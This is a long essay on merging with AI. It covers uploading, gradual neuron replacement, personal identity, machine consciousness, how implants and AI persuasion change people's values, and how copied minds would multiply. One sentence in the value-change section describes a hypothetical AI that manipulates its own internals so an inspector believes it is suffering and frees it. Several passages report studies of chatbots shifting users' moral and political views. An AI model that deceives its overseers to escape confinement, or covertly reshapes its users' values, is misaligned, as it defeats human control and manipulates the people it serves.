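The brain model is a better achievement than the video. Shiu and colleagues published it in 2024, and it correctly predicted which neurons would respond to some tastes and touches. A fair test of an emulation would go further by silencing the same neuron in the model and in living flies, or repeating the trial with the wiring shuffled, and comparing the results. Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation, has called for agreed standards of this kind. But comparing a model with other flies can show only that it behaves like a fly, not that it behaves like a particular individual, which is what a person paying for an upload would want.

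### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

In Moravec's procedure, a robot surgeon replaces an awake patient's brain with a simulation, one group of neurons at a time. While the patient holds down a button, the simulation takes over from the next group, and the surgeon removes those neurons only if the patient notices no difference. The robot would have to replace a thousand neurons every second to finish in under three years.

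Chalmers gave the best-known argument that a patient would stay conscious as chips gradually replaced their neurons, in "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" (1995). Suppose that silicon can't support experience, and that surgeons replace the neurons one by one with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The patient's experience must then disappear either suddenly or gradually. If it disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron among billions ends all experience, which seems incredible. If it fades, then at some stage the patient must look at bright red clothes and experience only a faint pink. But the chips control speech and judgement just as the neurons did, so the patient sincerely insists that the clothes look bright red. The patient is alert and rational, yet completely wrong about what they are experiencing. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded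 that the chips would probably support experience.

John Searle had already imagined a more frightening outcome in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). His patient realizes they are going blind and tries to tell the doctors, but hears their own voice say that they can see perfectly well. Chalmers's assumptions rule this out, because the thought "I am going blind" would have to occur somewhere, but every part of the brain is doing exactly what it did when the patient could see.

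A patient whose consciousness fades while they believe all is well is harder to rule out. Some people who lose their sight through brain damage insist that they can see, but they usually have other serious impairments, unlike the clear-headed patient in the argument. Chalmers relies on a strong intuition that such a clear-headed patient couldn't exist, and nobody can check it until chips can do everything neurons do.

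Someone could also stay conscious throughout the procedure and be a different person at the end. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers imagined replacing 1 per cent of a brain each month. If the person survives each operation, they survive all 100, after which none of the biological brain is left. An earlier case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes this reasoning look unsafe. Surgeons replace a man's cells, a few at a time, with cells like those of the actress Greta Garbo. No single operation changes much, but the person at the end has Garbo's body, character and apparent memories.

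Making the change gradually is therefore not enough to ensure that the person survives. If Chalmers's patient survives and Parfit's doesn't, it is probably because Chalmers's patient keeps their memories and character. But copying the whole brain at once would preserve those too. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argued on similar grounds in 2015 that anyone who would trust gradual replacement should also trust scanning and copying.

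### When the original wakes beside the copy

Suppose a future scanner could read a brain without harming it. A woman falls asleep in the scanner. In the morning she wakes there, and an upload wakes in a computer with the same memory of falling asleep. They can't both be the woman who fell asleep, because they would then be the same person, and one of them might have a headache while the other didn't. If the technicians offered to kill the woman in the scanner because the upload had worked, she would have good reason to refuse, but the upload would be exactly the same if the scan had killed her.

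On the bodily view, which the philosopher Eric Olson defended in *The Human Animal* (1997), people are living organisms. An upload would therefore be a new being with someone else's memories, and the woman is right to refuse. Brain transplants are the main difficulty for this view, because if surgeons moved her brain into another body, most people would say that she had gone with it.

The psychological view explains that case better. It holds that a person continues wherever there is a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and character traits, each causing the next. An upload could continue the chain, but the woman in the bed continues it too. Defenders usually add that the person survives in the upload only if nobody else has an equally good claim to be her. This has the odd result that she could survive as the upload if the scan killed her body, but not if it left her body alive.

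Moravec and Kurzweil think of a person as a pattern, somewhat as a novel is a pattern of words that survives in any copy. In Moravec's version, both the woman and the upload are the person who lay down, so destroying one copy need not end that person. Unlike a copy of a novel, though, the woman would still feel it if someone hurt her, however well the upload was doing. Kurzweil has doubted that a copy of him would be him while he was still alive, and he prefers gradual replacement.

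| View | The scan kills the original | The original also wakes | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | The person dies | The original is the person | The person dies at some point |
| Psychological, with no rivals | The person survives | The original has the better claim | The person survives |
| Pattern | The person survives | Both are the person | The person survives |
| Parfit | What matters survives | What matters survives twice | What matters survives |

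Parfit thought these views all try to answer a question that matters less than it seems to. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a man's brain into a different body. If only one half survived, most people would say the man had survived with it. If both survived, he couldn't be identical to two people, but it would be strange to call a double success a death. Parfit concluded that what matters is that someone in the future has the right psychological connections to the person now, not that they are the same person, and more than one person can have those connections.

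Parfit would tell the woman that if she were dying, the upload would be about as good for her as going on living. He found the idea consoling, because it made his own death seem less important. Many people who accept his reasoning would still be afraid, because they want to have tomorrow's experiences themselves, and the woman in the bed won't have the upload's experiences. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 54 per cent of those who answered regarded uploading as death and about 27 per cent as survival.

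### Schneider's objection and the case for waiting

Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that someone could pay for an enhancement and cease to exist without anyone noticing. The being who woke up would remember consenting to the procedure and would report that it went well. She directs the argument mainly at people who think of themselves as patterns. If a person is a pattern of memories and ways of thinking, then replacing those ways of thinking with much better ones changes the pattern, and a large enough change results in a different person. Copying the pattern exactly would avoid this problem but raise the problem of the woman and the upload.

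A common reply is that people also change gradually in ordinary life. The body replaces most of the proteins in a brain within weeks or months, and a person of fifty shares few beliefs or ambitions with the child they were at five, yet people don't regard growing up as dying. The protein comparison is weaker than it looks, because most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime and rebuild themselves from the same kinds of molecules, a process that a silicon part would end. The childhood comparison is better, since it shows that a person can survive enormous mental changes if they happen slowly and the person takes part in them.

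Survival also doesn't require continuous brain activity. In some heart operations, surgeons cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients wake up as themselves. This supports the view that a preserved brain still holds the person, but it gives less support to the idea that a person would survive being copied, because these patients keep their original brains.

Schneider's objection is strongest against procedures that replace or copy the brain and weakest against an implant that leaves it intact. She doesn't claim to know which theory of identity is true. She recommends "metaphysical humility", meaning that people should be slow to risk their lives on a philosophical answer nobody can check.

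An optimist could argue that if a healthy person can expect another 50 years and an upload might live for 1,000, uploading today offers more expected years than never uploading, even if the chance of surviving it is only 6 per cent. But someone who waits until they are dying keeps nearly all of the 50 years and can still take the same chance at the end, when the technology will probably be safer. Nicholas Agar made a related argument in *Humanity's End* (2010), adding that medicine good enough for uploading would probably also keep biological people healthy for much longer, so they would give up more by risking an upload.

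For a healthy person who wants to live longer, waiting to upload is generally much better than doing it early, although the chance that a sudden accident could destroy the brain is some reason not to wait too long. Waiting doesn't suit someone who wants to keep up with AI, because they would have to upload before AI got too far ahead. Healthy people who merge for that reason would therefore have to take the risk early, when they have the most to lose and the procedure is least reliable.

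### Whether an artificial brain would feel anything

An upload could have all of a person's memories and still have no conscious experience, in which case nobody would enjoy the longer life or the greater intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a future full of economic and technological marvels with nobody to benefit from them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Its inhabitants could still talk about their feelings, because an accurate emulation of someone who talks about feelings would do the same.

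Functionalists hold that experience depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of. On this view, neurons matter because they carry and combine signals, so anything that did this in the same way would feel the same. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took a version of functionalism as their working assumption in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They drew on the main scientific theories of consciousness to list features that a conscious machine might need, such as a central "workspace" that makes information available to the whole system. A faithful upload of a human brain would have any of these features that the brain has. If functionalism is true, an upload is therefore far more likely to be conscious than an AI that only talks like a person.

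Those who hold the biological view think that proposals to copy or replace the brain treat it too much like a computer. Searle argued that simulating a mind doesn't create one, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Functionalists reply that a simulated calculator really does add. They disagree about whether experience is like arithmetic, which a simulation can actually carry out, or like rain, which it can only represent. Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that it may be more like rain. A brain has no clear division between software and hardware, because each cell's signals are closely tied to the processes that keep the cell alive. Seth suspects that experience arises from how organisms sense and regulate their own bodies, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

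Rosa Cao raised a difficulty in 2022 for the chips in Chalmers's argument. A neuron also responds to drifting chemicals, changes shape, uses oxygen and affects the blood flow around it. A part that did all this might have to be so much like a neuron that it would be alive. A functionalist can answer that most of these jobs don't affect the person's thoughts and that a chip could leave them out, but the worm experiments make it risky to assume which jobs can be left out.

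Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies that copying a brain and replacing it could have different results for consciousness. The theory ties experience to the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system, regardless of the program running on it. Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues (2024) analyzed a simple computer simulating a small network and found that the computer lacked the network's causal structure, even when it copied every step. On this theory, an upload on an ordinary computer would feel nothing, while a brain rebuilt from chips wired like neurons might feel as much as before. The theory is very controversial. The Cogitate Consortium tested it against global workspace theory in 256 people and reported in 2025 that some central predictions of both had failed.

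Artificial parts already in use don't show whether an artificial part of the brain could support experience. A cochlear implant lets people experience sound, but it replaces cells in the ear, and the brain is still biological. Schneider has proposed a more direct test, in which surgeons temporarily replace a part of the brain that matters for experience with a chip and ask the patient whether anything is missing. David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel objected in 2021 that if the chip worked perfectly, the patient would say that nothing was missing whether or not this was true. A patient who did report a loss might just have a faulty chip. These problems also apply to Moravec's button.

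Researchers may still learn more from ordinary brains, for example by comparing brain processes people are aware of with similar ones they aren't. Such work could make one theory of consciousness much more credible than its rivals before anyone has to choose an operation. Until then, asking uploads whether they are conscious won't help, however many there are. If most people had uploaded and the biological view turned out to be right, the loss would be almost complete, so a society that allowed uploading would have a strong reason to make sure many people stayed biological.

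## Whether people would go on caring about the same things

Someone could survive getting an implant, or even having their whole brain replaced, and come out wanting different things. A man who merges with AI to protect his family has gained little if he later stops caring about them. Value change is a change in what a person ultimately cares about, whether or not they would have approved of it beforehand. Learning a better way to get something doesn't count. A mother who moves her son to another school still cares about him, but if she stopped caring how he was doing, her values would have changed.

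### Approval before and after the change

People would approve of some changes to their values beforehand. A man who is ashamed of being selfish might want an implant that made him care more about others, and if it worked, he would have the values he already wished for. People would approve of other changes only afterwards. Suppose a religious woman gets an implant to improve her memory, slowly stops caring about God, and is glad of it, although she would have refused the operation if a doctor had warned her. A device or its maker can also change users' values without their choosing it, for example through an update that makes them a little fonder of spending money.

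Users may come to like an imposed change too, so their approval is weak evidence that the change was good for them. The religious woman now judges the loss of her faith by standards that no longer include faith. If a device changes people's standards, nearly all of them may be pleased with the result, whether or not it benefits them.

Suppose that 95 per cent of people would approve afterwards of a good change and 90 per cent of a bad one. By Bayes' rule,

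$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{approval})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{approval})} = \frac{0.95}{0.90}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}.$$

If a change was equally likely to be good or bad, a person's approval raises the probability that it was good from 50 to 51 per cent. A complaint is much more informative and lowers the probability to 33 per cent, because 10 per cent of people complain about a bad change and only 5 per cent about a good one.

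When a brain implant changes how a patient thinks, doctors can sometimes switch it off and ask whether the patient wants to keep using it. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator let him move but made him manic. Without it, he was bedridden but able to make decisions. His doctors switched it off and asked what he wanted, and he chose to live with it on, even though this meant staying in a psychiatric hospital. Few people with an AI in their heads could return to their earlier selves like this, because switching the AI off would not undo what they had learned or come to love while it was on.

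### How merging could change values

Electrical stimulation of the brain can change what someone enjoys without giving them any reason to enjoy it. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man who received deep brain stimulation in a region involved in reward, as a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some months later he developed a passion for Johnny Cash and stopped listening to anything else. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to the music he had listened to before. This is a single case, and a taste in music is not an ultimate value, but an implant that acted on reward could presumably also affect how much someone enjoyed work or the company of their children.

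Advice works more slowly and leaves people free to disagree. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which analysed 1,291 writing sessions, found that people who wrote with an opinionated AI evaluated and expanded on its ideas instead of drawing their own from memory. Someone who works this way for years may reject many suggestions and still rarely find out what they would have thought of by themselves. Gutoreva and colleagues warn that users may come to see AI-generated preferences as part of who they are. An implant that only reads the brain would not remove this risk. niplav imagines an AI that arranges its internal workings so that a person inspecting them thinks it is suffering from its confinement. The person might then free it out of pity.

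People who merge to keep up with AI would also have a reason to get rid of traits that slow them down, such as boredom, doubt and grief. These traits are hard to separate from things people value. Someone who no longer grieved might finish more work after a friend's death, but they might no longer be attached to their friends in the same way. Competition among copied minds could also favor those without these traits.

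New experiences change people's preferences even when no one is trying to change them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. (People could pick both.) The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those asked to discuss personal topics and hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal ones.

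This may not have been a change in values. In two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who talked to an AI about an emotional experience found it more supportive than they had expected, including people who had asked for a human and got the AI. They may have wanted support all along and learned that an AI could provide it. But over time, a preference for getting support from an AI can change what people value. Someone who confides in an AI for ten years might end up with fewer close friends and care less about having any.

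Greater understanding could also unsettle a person's values. niplav mentions "ontological crises", in which someone learns that the world is not made of what they thought. Someone who wants above all to save souls but stops believing in them has to decide what that wish was really about. Ordinary people sometimes go through this, and people whose intelligence grew very quickly might do so often.

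### Personality after deep brain stimulation

The best evidence on implants comes from deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, asked patients before surgery to name the three characteristics they most feared losing. Patients most often named characteristics such as humour, friendliness and optimism. The patients and a partner or relative then rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic before the operation and six and twelve months afterwards.

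The average ratings rose. Of the 49 patients who completed the study, 23 reported a substantial increase in at least one of their three characteristics and four reported a substantial loss. Partners and relatives, who had known the patients for an average of 34 years, gave similar figures. This design largely avoids the problem of approval afterwards, because the patients chose the standard before surgery. But all the patients had surgery at one hospital, and there was no comparison group.

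Other studies are more worrying. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2015), Pham and colleagues tested 40 patients before surgery and three months after, and found a shift towards impulsivity. Relatives said the patients thought less about consequences. Pham's patients rated themselves as unchanged on this point, according to *Becoming more oneself?*, an interview study of 18 people who had deep brain stimulation for OCD.

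*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper disagreement. Seventeen patients with stimulators, and a close relative of each, were asked to look back at how the patient had changed. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable (kinder and more trusting). Seven relatives thought the patient had become less agreeable, although the paper's abstract gives the number as four. The relatives may have been wrong, or tired from years of caregiving. But if the stimulation had made patients less considerate, it might also have made them less able to notice the change.

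Researchers disagree about how often stimulation causes such changes. Parkinson's disease itself can alter mood and personality, as *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams* points out in reply to Gilbert and colleagues. The drugs that treat it can too. In Scharfenort's study, 15 patients had a drug pump instead of a stimulator, and 11 of their relatives also reported more anxiety and emotional instability. A randomized trial could separate the effects of surgery from those of the illness, but *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) found a lack of such trials. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argued in 2018 that much of the ethical debate had grown out of very few first-hand studies.

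Part of the disagreement is over what "personality" means. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* describes one author who uses the word for a person's lasting dispositions and others who include movement and sensation. In psychiatry, a change in personality may also be the aim of treatment rather than a side effect. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* cites two researchers who regard the treatment as a failure if the patient's personality stays the same. Most of those patients would probably approve of the change beforehand, since they hope to return to who they were before the illness.

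Merner's study is probably the best guide for a patient considering the operation, because it followed people over time and measured what they cared about. Serious losses were uncommon but did happen. The results are less reassuring about merging with AI, because stimulators for Parkinson's disease deliver steady pulses to circuits that control movement. An implant that learned what its user wanted and could adjust how rewarding things felt would act far more directly on values.

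### How long an AI's influence lasts

Biased writing assistants can shift their users' opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found this for opinions about social media. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) found the same in two experiments, in which 2,582 people wrote with biased autocomplete. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and warning them about the bias did not prevent this. The topics included the death penalty and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

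An AI can affect people's priorities even without taking a side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The others read a fixed list of considerations that the same three models had produced. On a standard questionnaire, those who talked to an AI gave more weight to personal interests, such as success, and less to obligations towards others than those who read the list. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, but it had almost disappeared by the next task, which everyone did without an AI.

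The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. In Teng, Zhong and colleagues' *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discussed some of them with a chatbot for about five minutes each. The chatbot argued for a more lenient view of acts the person had rated above 5 and a stricter view of those rated below 5. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for a stricter view, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings fell by about half a point when it argued for leniency, and stayed lower. People found this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral topics.

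The study was small, and its design means that a statistical effect could be mistaken for the chatbot's influence. Extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The control ratings started at an average of about 5.4, so they had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a larger experiment that randomly assigned the direction of the chatbot's push would be more convincing.

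In larger studies, much of the effect of AI persuasion faded. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after one month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after a conversation. The AI had moved people by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, of which 1.9 points remained. Human persuaders, including champion debaters, had moved people by 7.3 points, but no detectable effect remained. In a separate experiment, the AI raised donations to charity, but the effect was gone about four and a half months later.

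If opinions had kept fading at the pace of the first month, practically nothing would have been left after ten. The studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a small part of the effect is fairly durable. People who lived with an AI would also hear from it again before its influence had faded. Suppose each conversation shifts an opinion by d points and a share r of any shift survives until the next one. The total shift just after a conversation then approaches

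$$\frac{d}{1-r}.$$

If 40 per cent of a conversation's effect survives for a month, monthly conversations would eventually keep the opinion shifted about 1.7 times as far as one conversation would, and weekly ones about five times as far. Real effects would level off sooner, because arguments become less persuasive with repetition and people hear other views. Nobody has measured where they would level off. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), controlled studies of how AI affects its users typically last only weeks.

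A faster link might make an AI more persuasive. In the 2026 study, the AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. The AI had been more persuasive because it could make more factual claims, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. An implant would increase this advantage only if the user could take in claims faster than by reading. Zheng and Meister's work on how slowly the brain processes information makes that doubtful.

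Most of these experiments measured opinions on particular questions. A person can change their mind about prison policy and still care just as much about justice. Opinions also don't reliably predict behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI could change both attitudes and behaviour, but that the conversations that changed attitudes most did not tend to be the ones that changed behaviour most. So there is good evidence that AI can change people's views without their noticing, but little evidence yet that it can permanently change what they ultimately care about.

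### A hundred small upgrades

Values could also change a great deal through steps that each seem harmless. Suppose that every upgrade to a person's implant keeps 99 per cent of what they value at the time, and that they look at each one and approve. After 100 upgrades, the share of their original values that remains is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If each upgrade removed 1% of what remained of a person's original concerns, half would be gone after 69 upgrades. The person would have agreed to each small loss without ever agreeing to the total, and each time they would have compared the result with the person they were just before that upgrade.

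The figure depends on the assumptions that values can be counted, that all of them are equally important and equally likely to be lost, that lost values never return, and that each upgrade removes something new.

| What happens at each upgrade | Original values left after 100 upgrades |
|---|---|
| The person loses 1% of those that remain | 37% |
| The person loses 0.1% of those that remain | 90% |
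| As in the first row, but 1% of the lost values return each time | 57% |
| Every upgrade alters the same 1% | 99% |
| The person refuses any upgrade that would leave less than 90% | 90%, because they stop after ten |

The last row uses a fixed reference point. Before the first upgrade, the person writes down what they most want to keep, as Merner's patients did, and judges every upgrade against that list instead of their current wishes. But after a few upgrades they may regard the list as the work of a more ignorant person and want to rewrite it, so they might ask someone without an implant to hold the list and give that person the power to refuse.

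A right to reverse an upgrade would offer limited protection, because someone who likes their new values won't use it. It would work better to have the upgrade end automatically after a year and let the person decide, back in their earlier state, whether to renew it. This is often feasible with a drug or a stimulator. It is much harder to undo changes the brain has made in response to an implant, and harder still to restore the earlier state once surgeons have removed part of the brain. An upload could store a copy of its earlier self and ask the copy whether to keep the changes, but the copy would be another person with an interest in the answer.

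Losing 63 per cent of one's values is not always bad, as growing up shows. It depends on which values are lost and what replaces them, and the calculation does not measure either.

### Choosing to become someone else

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to radical enhancement, meaning the raising of human abilities far beyond their present limits. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he argued that some experiences are valuable to humans because of the kind of beings they are, and that humans can reasonably prefer them even if posthumans would enjoy something better. Similarly, parents love their own child without believing that the child is better than all others. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he added that radical enhancement would change how people evaluate most of their lives. He compares it with *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which the aliens' replacements for people are content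 and urge everyone else to join them, but their contentment gives the others no reason to agree.

Growing up complicates this argument. Puberty profoundly changes what people want, and children often find the prospect unappealing, but no one advises them to avoid it. One could reply that adults have good evidence that they are wiser than children because they have been children themselves, while nobody has comparable evidence about radically enhanced people. But that evidence might emerge later, so this reply supports caution about the first upgrades more than it supports Agar's preference for staying human.

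L. A. Paul develops the problem further in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what something is like when nothing else could. Some also change what people care about most. Her best-known example is a person who is offered the chance to become a vampire. The person's friends have all accepted, and they say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand it. People are usually advised to choose by estimating how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. But this person can't imagine life as a vampire well enough to judge it, and doesn't know whether to judge it by a human's values or a vampire's.

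The philosopher Richard Pettigrew answered in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people can give some weight to both. Suppose that by a woman's present values, staying as she is scores 10 and merging scores 4, while by the values she would have afterwards, staying scores 2 and merging scores 9. If her present values get weight w, she should merge when

$$4w + 9(1-w) > 10w + 2(1-w),$$

which is true if w is less than about 0.54. With equal weights she should just about go ahead. The calculation is reasonable for something like parenthood, but it is unsafe for a device whose maker can influence the later score. If her present values got 90 per cent of the weight, merging would still win if the implant made her delighted enough to score it above 56. Later values should probably count for little when someone designed them to favour the product.

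Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become. That may be a good way to decide whether to have a child or move abroad. It works poorly for someone considering merging with AI for safety, because their reason for merging is to protect what they care about now.

Kevin Warwick, an engineer then at the University of Reading, expected merging with machines to change people's values, and he wanted to do it anyway. In 2002 surgeons connected an array of 100 electrodes to a nerve in his arm, and he used it to control a robotic hand. In "Cyborg Morals, Cyborg Values, Cyborg Ethics" (2003) he argued that someone whose nervous system was part human and part machine would have values that reflected that mix, and might care less about ordinary humans. His own implant can't confirm this, because it was in his arm for about three months and took no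 part in his thinking. But because Warwick supports merging, his argument is difficult for anyone who hopes that merged people would protect everyone else.

### The reply from Bostrom and Ord

Bostrom's reply in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* begins with small improvements that most people would welcome, such as better health, a clearer mind and a deeper enjoyment of music. He thinks a person could change a great deal through such improvements and still be the same person. He says it would help if the changes came gradually, added abilities without removing old ones, and were each freely chosen by the person. It would also help if the person kept their memories and many of their basic desires and relationships.

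The hundred upgrades are gradual and the person chooses each one, so they meet two of these conditions. Together they violate the condition about basic desires, although no single upgrade does. Bostrom's list is therefore more demanding than it looks, because it requires comparing the person after the whole series with the person at the start. If an enhancement met all his conditions, most of the worry about value change would disappear.

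Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord also proposed a way to detect status quo bias, a prejudice in favour of things as they are. In "The Reversal Test" (2006) they consider people who believe that raising some quality, such as intelligence, would have bad results. If these people think that lowering it would also be bad, they need to explain why the present level happens to be about the best one. If they can't, their view is probably due to status quo bias.

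The test works well against some objections to implants. Someone might say that a better memory would make people colder, because they would never forget being wronged. Few who say so would take a drug that worsened their memory to become more forgiving. Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to oppose a change in either direction, for instance that the change itself would be costly or risky.

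The reversal test is harder to apply to ultimate values. A father may not want an implant that makes him love his daughter less, or one that makes him love her so much that he neglects everyone else. If he cares about her and about other people, he already has a reason to refuse both, and he doesn't have to prove that his present love is at the best possible level. The test is strongest for qualities that people want for what they do, as they mostly want memory, and weakest when a change would alter the purposes those qualities serve.

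### Whether a hybrid would keep human values

Defenders of merging can say that a hybrid at least starts with human values, whereas the makers of a separate AI have to put them there. This is an advantage, because no one has to specify what a living person cares about before that person can act on it. niplav ranks the options from biological humans, through humans with interfaces and uploads, to AI systems that imitate humans. niplav would trust an upload much further than an imitation learned from human behaviour, which may fail badly in situations unlike those it learned from.

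But a hybrid starts with one person's values, which may include cruelty or a wish to dominate. It may also lose the good ones. Suppose developers gave a separate AI 60 per cent of human values and it kept them. A hybrid that lost 1 per cent of its remaining values at each upgrade would fall below 60 per cent after 51 upgrades. These percentages don't show which values are missing, and an AI that shared most human values but cared nothing about suffering could be worse than a hybrid that had lost half of its own. Still, the comparison shows that starting closer to human values is not enough if the hybrid keeps changing.

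A clear-headed hybrid who cares about their children has a reason to refuse an upgrade that would end that care, and greater intelligence could help them foresee which upgrades would. This protects them only against changes they can predict and decline. It does little against slow persuasion by the AI, and an implant's maker could bypass it with an update that first made users less worried about updates.

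Merging could also weaken people's ability to judge an AI. People who are separate from it, and whose minds it hasn't altered, can compare what it does with what they want, and object. If they merge with it, what they want may change along with the AI. A society could keep some of this protection if many people stayed unmerged and had the power to stop an upgrade, provided that merged people kept listening to them.

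## Reproduction by copying and design, and what competition would select

Even if nobody's values changed after merging, a population's values would change if some minds made more copies of themselves than others. Uploads that were happy to be copied would soon outnumber those that refused. Hybrids could not reproduce this way because half of each is a living brain, but the company that supplied the AI half could copy that half as often as it liked.

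### What birth does that copying would not

Birth and childhood are slow, so a country has years to build schools and create jobs before its newest citizens can work or vote. A pregnancy produces a "drooling baby", as Shulman and Bostrom put it in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), whereas a copied adult would be ready to work and vote on the first day.

A child also gets only half of their genes from each parent, and after ten generations an ancestor's average share is about a thousandth. So nobody can fill a country with people like themselves, however many children they have. Copying would preserve a whole mind, including its opinions, for any number of generations.

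Adults have to raise a newborn they do not yet know. Parents teach their children what they believe, and the children reject some of it, so each generation reconsiders what the last one took for granted. Raising a child also ties adults to someone helpless who will probably outlive them. A copy would be cheaper to produce because it would need no upbringing, but its maker might feel no attachment to it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that companies and states could produce minds without any of a parent's sympathy for them.

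### Four ways to make a mind without birth

Postbiological reproduction could take four forms, and AI developers already do something like each of them with software that may feel nothing.

| Method | What the new mind starts with | Who chooses its values | Nearest present example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | All the original's memories and habits | Nobody, since it keeps the original's | Running a second instance of an AI model |
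| Edited copy | The original's mind with some changes | The editor, in part | Giving a finished model further training |
| Combined mind | Parts of two or more minds | Whoever picks the parts | Averaging several versions of one model |
| Designed mind | Whatever its designers put in | The designers, if their methods work | Training a new model |

Combining minds is the closest of the four to having a child, but it would probably be the hardest to do with human minds. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged the internal settings of several versions of one image-recognition model and got a more accurate model. This worked because the versions came from the same original, so their parts still matched. Two people's brains don't match neuron for neuron, and nobody knows how to merge their memories.

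Exact copying requires the least understanding, because an engineer can duplicate a file without knowing what any of it means. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson expects early uploads to reproduce almost entirely by copying. He thinks simulating the growth of a child's brain would be too difficult at first and a poor investment later, since copied adults could start work at once.

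### How fast copies could multiply

If a mind and all its copies each make one new copy a month, the number of minds after m months is

$$N = 2^m.$$

One mind becomes 4,096 in a year. After 33 months there are about 8.6 billion, more than the present human population.

Human populations grow far more slowly than this. The world's population grew fastest in the 1960s, at about 2 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in 35 years. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, are among the fastest-growing human groups on record. Hanson notes that they averaged nine children per family for a century, and for much of that time their numbers doubled about every 17 years. At that rate, a 4,096-fold increase takes about two centuries.

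Each copy would need a computer, so the limit on copying would be how fast factories and power stations could be built. Hanson imagines uploads in bodies 7 millimetres tall that think 260 times as fast as people and use 16 watts each. He suggests billions could live in one high-rise building, given enough power and cooling. A billion would use 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors.

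Even that depends on computers that nobody has built and on a brain needing only 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for reproducing the brain's spikes was a thousand times higher. Running the uploads at human speed would save most of the power. Still, the population could double every month only as long as the supply of computers and electricity also doubled every month, and nothing in the history of industry suggests that supply could grow that fast for long.

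### Why copying would push wages down

Hanson expanded his 1994 argument into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which an "em" is an upload. He assumes that people learn to copy brains before they can build human-level AI, so human skills are still worth paying for.

His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have to find its own job because the original keeps hers. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. If lawyers earn far more than that, the copy could start in debt and pay for its own computer out of its wages.

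The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each adds to the supply of lawyers and so lowers the wage, but copying continues as long as the wage stays above the least she would accept. Other lawyers can't protect their pay by refusing to be copied, because a few willing ones are enough to bring wages down, provided they don't agree among themselves to keep wages up. The wage eventually falls to the lowest that any capable lawyer will work for, and that lawyer's copies do much of the work.

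Suppose that clients spend a fixed $10 billion a year on 100,000 lawyers, who earn $100,000 each, and that running an upload costs $1,000 a year. If ten million lawyers shared the same spending, each would earn $1,000, just enough to run an upload. Starting from one upload, copying could produce that many within two years if their number doubled every month.

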